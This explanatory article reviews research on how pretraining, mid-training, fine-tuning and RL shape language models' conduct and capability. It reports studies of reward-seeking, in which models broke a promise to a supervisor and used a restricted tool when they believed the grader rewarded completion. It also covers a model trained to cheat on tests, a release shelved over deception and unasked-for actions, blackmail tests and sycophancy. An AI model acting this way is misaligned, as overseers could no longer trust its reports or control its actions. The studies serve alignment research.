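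The largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, was trained on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers. In one version the dispatchers followed the charter, and in the other they maximized profit. Both versions of the model then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which the two motives led to the same choice. In tests where the motives led to different choices, each version usually followed the one in its documents. The charter version followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit version chose profit 92% of the time.

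The team then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favored the opposite motive. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13%, and profit-seeking in the other version fell from 92% to 46%. The charter model could still recall the rules and endorsed them in conversation at about the same rate, so interviewing it would not have revealed the change.

Two percent makes the contamination sound more trivial than it was. In a simple Bayesian picture, each example multiplies the odds between the two motives by

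P(example | charter) / P(example | profit)

For an example that fits both motives equally well, this ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. The 8,028 ambiguous examples therefore carried no information about motive, and all the relevant evidence in fine-tuning went against the intended motive. Real post-training would contain many examples that support it. The team also tried a mix with 10% of examples supporting each motive, and both motives still weakened, but this would also happen if the model were imitating contradictory examples.

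Other results don't depend on conflicting examples. In one experiment, fine-tuning demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air complied 53% of the time after mid-training on the charter, compared with 19% without it. For a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gain shrank when the team replaced documents that showed these clauses in action with general descriptions. In a second setting, which used an invented version of Python, compliance with undemonstrated rules fell during fine-tuning.

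The effect of mid-training also depended on the kind of post-training that followed. In a Gemma 4 model, mid-training on the charter increased charter-following by 34 percentage points when SFT came next, but by only 8 points when RL without written reasoning came next on the same kind of ambiguous task. The version that reasoned first sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

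Most conditions had a single training run, and fine-tuning for an invented shipping office is much narrower than training a commercial assistant. Baines and colleagues also copied published methods, and they expect leading laboratories to have better ones. Their results still make it seem less likely that documents can make up for mistakes in post-training. Errors in a reward are often consistent. For example, if a grader regularly scores a finished task above an honest report of failure, the model will keep receiving evidence that conflicts with the documents throughout RL.

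### Conduct that comes from reinforcement learning

Models can learn bad behavior from RL itself, in which a process called a grader scores their attempts. A reward-seeking model does what it believes the grader would score highly, even when its developer or user wants something else. The behavior that scores highly is often also what the developer or user wants, so ordinary tests can't distinguish a reward-seeking model from a well-aligned one.

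Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what the model believed. They took saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different points in an RL run for skill, before any safety training. They trained one version of each copy on synthetic documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another version on documents in which the preferences are reversed. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the grader gap as

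rate(grader favors f, developer opposes f) − rate(grader opposes f, developer favors f)

In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. A copy from early in training broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a copy from late in training, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

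Both copies had the same pretraining, so differences in pretraining data can't explain the growth. Pretraining may still have supplied the general knowledge of graders and tests that the model used. The trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. The documents made honesty more prominent whichever side they assigned it to, so the gap between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone.

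To check the method, Højmark and colleagues used a version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Its gap on a question of coding style was 86 points, versus 33 for the unmodified model. They warn that reward-seeking may be hard to train away, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards gets full marks, which leaves nothing for training to correct.

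RL can also improve a model's conduct. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. They report improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training scenarios, and these improvements persisted under adversarial pressure. A model's conduct therefore depends more on what RL rewards than on whether a developer uses RL.

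Poor conduct can keep a model from being released even when its developer expects it to be more capable. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that the company had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, cites the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, who said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. Neither report identifies the training stage responsible, so the case is better evidence of how much conduct matters to a release than of where the fault began.

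### Different answers for capability and conduct

Capability depends strongly on earlier training, and alignment has little effect on it either way. Adding text about good AI conduct lowered capability scores by a few points in *Alignment Pretraining* and made no significant difference in OpenAI's experiment, while changing the pretraining or mid-training data can move reasoning scores by 20 points or more. A developer can't expect alignment training to supply missing knowledge, but can use it without the model losing much skill.

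Pretraining data seems to affect a model's conduct most in situations that later training doesn't cover. In those situations, the model relies on what it has learned about how an AI behaves, and documents about good behavior can improve that default. Where later training does cover a situation, its examples and rewards usually have more influence than pretraining data, even when they are wrong. A developer with a flawed reward should therefore fix it before adding more documents about good behavior.

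Even careful alignment training can leave out situations nobody anticipated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone in that test, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. They can't rule out that Opus 4.5 would also act harmfully in situations they didn't test. Better pretraining data may help in such cases, but the evidence so far comes mostly from small models, invented settings and a few tests inside the labs that build the models.

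## Path dependence and the order of training

Training is path-dependent when the order of the material affects the finished model as well as its total content. Researchers use the idea to make three claims, listed here from weakest to strongest:

- Changing the order of training changes the finished model.
- Training history leaves differences that the usual tests don't show.
- Later training can't remove those differences at a reasonable cost.

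Experiments on small models support the weakest claim well. Some evidence suggests that hidden differences exist, but very little suggests that they are impractical to remove.

Some effect of order follows from how training works. Suppose a model takes one step on text A and one on text B. Whichever step comes second starts from parameters that the other has already changed. With a small learning rate η, the two orders produce parameters that differ by about

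η² · (H\_B g\_A − H\_A g\_B)

Here g is the gradient of the loss on each text, and H is the curvature of that loss. The difference is tiny for a single pair of steps, and mixing the texts thoroughly keeps it from building up. It can grow when a developer trains on a long block of one kind of text and then a long block of another, as happens between training stages.

### Six endings to one pretraining run

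Documents about well-behaved AI worked almost as well when Tice and colleagues added them only at the end of base training as when the model saw them throughout. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) tested directly whether the last text before fine-tuning has a special influence. They made six copies of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had trained on about 49 billion tokens, then trained each copy on another 500 million tokens from a different source: educational web pages, web pages chosen by a different filter, writing about values and AI conduct, safety text, mathematics, or synthetic textbooks. The safety text contained harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts.

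All six copies then went through the same SFT, which included examples of refusing harmful requests, and the same DPO on 60,000 pairs of answers. After SFT, the web and safety copies looked almost the same, differing by about a point on refusals, instruction following and general ability. The safety copy refused 88.2% of harmful requests and the web copy 89.5%.

DPO made both copies refuse less often, but by different amounts. The table gives the drop in percentage points, averaged over three seeds and excluding test prompts that overlapped with the safety text.

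| Test of harmful requests | Web copy | Safety copy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

The web copy therefore ended at about 57% and the safety copy at about 64%. Two thirds of the average difference comes from XSTest, which has only 200 unsafe prompts, so a different set of tests could have given a noticeably different figure.

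The type of text mattered, though it isn't clear why. Mathematics and the other web pages gave no protection. Writing about values had no consistent effect, even though it contained more explicit refusals than the safety text. The synthetic textbooks have little to do with harmful requests, yet after DPO the textbook copy's refusal rate was not significantly different from the safety copy's.

To separate order from content, Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on 500 million tokens of filtered web text and 500 million tokens of safety text, in opposite orders. DPO lowered refusal by an average of 20.9 points in the copy that finished with safety text and 35.9 points in the copy that finished with web text. Both had trained on the same material, so the difference is direct evidence that order matters.

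Reinforcement learning produced a similar gap. The team rewarded the web and safety copies for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and both reached about 59% accuracy. Refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web copy and 6.1 in the safety copy. Training on a second arithmetic task lowered it by 18.2 and 10.5 points, respectively. The gap also appeared in a Pythia model of the same size, where DPO lowered refusal by 25.3 points in the web copy and 10.5 in the safety copy, although those copies were less closely matched after SFT.

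Keeping more refusals didn't clearly make the model safer. A classifier for harmful answers showed at most a weak difference between the two OLMo copies. The OLMo safety copy also kept about 13 points more of its refusals than the web copy on harmless or borderline requests that a cautious model might refuse. The Pythia copies refused such requests equally often. The OLMo safety copy also scored 0.9 points lower on general ability.

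### Why the effect may fade in large models

Lu and colleagues repeated the web and safety comparison with models that had already trained for longer. With all test prompts included, the safety text preserved 9.1 points of refusal when it followed 49 billion tokens of training, 3.0 points after 504 billion tokens (with a standard deviation of 4.5 across seeds), and about 0.5 points after 4 trillion.

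This result matters most for large models because developers train them on trillions of tokens. The model that showed almost no effect is closer to a real product in its amount of training data than the model that showed a large effect.

The 500 million tokens had made up 1% of the earlier training, but now made up only about 0.01%. When the team kept the early model and cut the last block of text to 5 million tokens, also about 0.01%, the effect nearly disappeared. With 50 million tokens, it was still clear. These results suggest that the text's share of training matters more than its number of tokens. If so, a model trained on 4 trillion tokens would need about 40 billion tokens of safety text to match the original experiment. Olmo 3's mid-training used more than twice that many tokens, but safety text would normally be a small part of such a mix.

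The longer-trained model also had less room to show an effect, because its web copy still refused about 85% of harmful requests after DPO, including nearly all of those in AdvBench. The team didn't test a 1% share at 4 trillion tokens or a model with more than about 1 billion parameters, so the effect might return under those conditions.

### Differences that average scores hide

Two models can have the same average score and fail on different questions. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied this for sycophancy, the tendency to change an answer to suit the user. They tested 741 checkpoints from 30 open models, including several versions of Olmo 3. In each test, they wrote a verdict on a moral question into the model's side of the conversation, and the user then stated the opposite opinion without offering new evidence. They measured how much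 more often the model dropped the verdict after the user disagreed than after a neutral remark.

In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, this measure rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, when instruction data entered the mix. Post-training changed it by about 0.15 or less, lowering it in the Instruct version and raising it in the Think version. Most of the model's sycophancy was therefore present before preference training, which many researchers blame for it. The pattern differed in other models, such as Apertus, an open multilingual model in which the measure stayed low until SFT raised it from 0.10 to 0.27.

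The particular questions on which a model gave in depended mainly on its own post-training. Huang and Cai tried to predict each finished model's response to pressure, question by question, from earlier checkpoints. They scored the prediction as

I = 1 − (error using answers with and without pressure) / (error using only answers without pressure)

A score of 0 means the checkpoint's response to pressure adds nothing to the prediction, and a score of 1 means the prediction is perfect. For six finished models, their own DPO checkpoints scored between 0.85 and 0.98. The base models scored at most 0.15, and other assistants built on the same base scored at most 0.44.

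For example, Hermes 3 and Meta's assistant both come from the Llama 3.1 8B base. One question described someone who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. Pressure raised the chance of dropping the verdict from 12% to 94% for Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% for Meta's assistant. A developer who knows one model's weaknesses can't assume that the other shares them.

This supports the claim that models with similar scores can have different training histories. It is also evidence against the idea that pretraining leaves a permanent mark, because SFT and DPO replaced most of the base model's pattern. RL on its own replaced less of it. For five Olmo 3 models trained with RL directly from the base, the base scored 0.33 to 0.94 on a version of the measure that pooled several kinds of pressure. The study compared published models that differed in data, methods and length of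 training, so it can show where in training a change occurred but not what caused it.

Training order can also leave a trace in a model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on six sets of facts in turn, replacing people's names with random strings. A simple classifier could use the activations to distinguish names in the earliest set from those in the latest with over 90% accuracy. The team then trained the model for 30 more passes on all six sets mixed together, and accuracy fell to about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

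About a third of the classifier's advantage over guessing remained after training that did not reward preserving it. This is good evidence that training leaves a lasting trace, but not that the trace is harmful. The model needed extra fine-tuning before it could identify, with about 80% accuracy, when a name had appeared in its training.

### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning harder

More pretraining can make a fine-tuned model worse, even though it nearly always improves the base model. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* by giving the same instruction tuning to checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. The checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens then scored more than 2% worse on several benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about the same as the one pretrained on 1.5 trillion.

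They call this catastrophic overtraining and explain it by growing sensitivity: the same change to the parameters does more damage in a model that has trained for longer. They demonstrated this by adding random noise to the parameters of small models, and analyzed it in a two-layer linear network that learns strong features of its data before weak ones. Learning a feature of strength s lowers the network's loss by s². Later disturbance of the parameters adds an error of 2dγ²s, where d is the network's width and γ is the size of the disturbance. The net change in loss is therefore roughly

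(2dγ² − s) · s

A strong feature is worth learning because s is larger than 2dγ². The features left to learn late in training are weak, and the disturbance outweighs their contribution.

Another explanation, proposed by Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, is that lowering the learning rate makes models fragile. As the rate falls, training can settle in sharper regions, where small parameter changes have large effects. In the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3, estimated sharpness held steady while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the developers lowered it. Forgetting during fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

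The timing is persuasive, but Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove causation. In Springer and colleagues' small-model experiments, every run ended at a learning rate of zero, and longer runs still did worse after fine-tuning. Token count, or the extra time spent at low learning rates, may therefore also matter.

Developers can limit the damage by lowering the learning rate during fine-tuning, which preserved more general ability at the same training loss in four models with 1 billion parameters. This has little downside, although Springer and colleagues found that too low a rate can leave the model worse at the new task. Developers can also change pretraining. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that an optimizer that avoids sharp regions of the loss landscape delayed overtraining in 60-million-parameter models. Higher peak learning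 rates and shorter decay periods also improved the balance between learning and forgetting, even when they raised the base model's loss.

Weight decay can have a similar effect. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained five groups of models, varying the weight decay within each group, and fine-tuned them on reasoning tasks. In four of the groups, the best fine-tuned model came from a higher weight decay than the one that gave the lowest pretraining loss, so choosing a base model by loss alone would have missed it.

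The clearest cases of overtraining so far come from small models with extremely long training. The affected OLMo model was trained on about 3,000 tokens per parameter, compared with 170 for the larger Olmo 3. Springer and colleagues found no overtraining in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

### Loss of plasticity

A model that loses plasticity becomes slower to learn anything new. This differs from overtraining, which makes a model change too easily and forget what it knew. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) looked for plasticity loss in models with 5 million to 314 million parameters. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens per language, and repeated the cycle many times. After each cycle, they trained a copy on Vietnamese, measured how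 quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy.

At first, practice with other languages helped the larger models learn Vietnamese. Eventually every model began to learn it more slowly, and this generally started later in larger models. The fitted starting point was

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.8269

P is the number of parameters outside the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each token. T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks. The formula predicts a decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters, 9 trillion for one with 7 billion, and about 32 trillion for one with 32 billion. The last figure is nearly six times as many tokens as Olmo 3 was pretrained on. These are long extrapolations, because the largest model tested had 314 million parameters.

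The start of the decline is also only an early warning. For the 27-million-parameter model, the formula puts that start at about 90 billion tokens, but the model didn't become slower than it had been after the first cycle until 320 billion. Models lost plasticity even without abrupt changes of language. When Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained their three smallest models on a constant mix of all eight languages, all three lost plasticity, and the 27-million-parameter one took 475 billion tokens to become slower than it was at the start.

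The team found inactive units, larger parameters and poorly functioning attention heads in some of the declining models, but none of these explained every case. Resetting inactive units or using stronger weight decay might help, but the team didn't test either in this setting. The study therefore shows that long training can slow later learning, but not that restoring the ability to learn would take too much training. Catch-up tests measure the training needed more directly, and mid-training has repaired weak reasoning with a small fraction of the training used in the original pretraining.

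### How similar separate training runs become

If history had a strong effect on everything a model learns, separate training runs should end up very different. At the start of training, tiny changes can indeed send a network to a different solution. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, made two identical copies of a small image classifier, changed one weight in one of them, and trained both on the same data in the same order. They then looked for a barrier between the finished networks, defined as the largest value of

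ℓ(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αℓ(θ) − (1 − α)ℓ(θ′)

for α between 0 and 1. The two sets of parameters are θ and θ′, and ℓ is the training loss. A large barrier means that a blend of the two networks works much worse than either one. One changed weight at the start was enough to produce a large barrier, but sensitivity had fallen sharply by 0.5% of the way through training.

The two networks still performed about equally well, so a different solution isn't necessarily worse. Pretraining made fine-tuning more stable in image models, but in language models, including OLMo, longer pretraining sometimes made it less stable, which fits the findings on overtraining.

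Language models trained with different random seeds partly converge. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. The models' predictions became similar as they learned how common each word is, drifted apart as they began to use context, and then slowly became more alike again. Larger models converged faster in this last phase, while the smallest never really did. Predictions were most alike for frequent words and grammatical words such as "the". For rare words, models could end up less alike than before training.

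The most extensive evidence of a common path comes from Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They trained 18 models with three different network designs and saved 1,314 checkpoints. They also analyzed existing models with up to 12 billion parameters, some of them trained on another corpus. In every model, predictions first followed the frequency of single words, then of word pairs, then of longer sequences. These frequencies and the similarity in meaning between a word and its context together explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities the models gave to words.

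From step 80 onward, predictions from the 18 new models correlated at 0.93 or higher across seeds and designs. This is strong evidence against the idea that chance differences early in training determine how a language model predicts ordinary text. It is much weaker evidence about conduct or about how a model will respond to further training. The copies in Lu and colleagues' experiment also looked alike until DPO began.

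### Reuse inside organizations

Path dependence can also come from the organization that builds a model. A developer might keep an old checkpoint, tokenizer or data pipeline even after a better option appears, because replacing it would mean repeating expensive work.

Reuse of trained models is well documented. Huang and Cai note that Olmo 3 Instruct started from the SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 Think, and several companies have built assistants on the same Llama base. Reusing a base model saves a lot of compute, since base training took most of Olmo 3's GPU time. Developers also reuse the output of earlier models, as the Olmo team did for SFT.

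A borrowed tokenizer can shape a new model in ways its developers wouldn't otherwise choose. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used Qwen3's tokenizer, which has 151,680 tokens. Based on the network proportions they give, their smallest model had roughly ten times as many parameters in its embedding table as in the rest of the model. A tokenizer is harder to change after the model is trained, because each entry in the embedding table belongs to a particular token.

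Weight decay offers the best evidence that a habit can outlast its usefulness. A value of 0.1 has become a common default, but Han and colleagues got better fine-tuned models with higher values in all five of their groups. They point out that different teams often handle pretraining and post-training, sometimes at different times, so the people who choose a base model may never see how well it adapts. Still, this is a weak example of lock-in, because a developer can change the setting in the next run at no extra cost.

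Lock-in means that a developer keeps a checkpoint, tokenizer or pipeline it knows is worse than the alternative, because switching would cost too much. None of these studies measures switching costs or follows such a decision inside a company. It is plausible that organizations get stuck with early choices, but for now the argument rests on reasoning about incentives.
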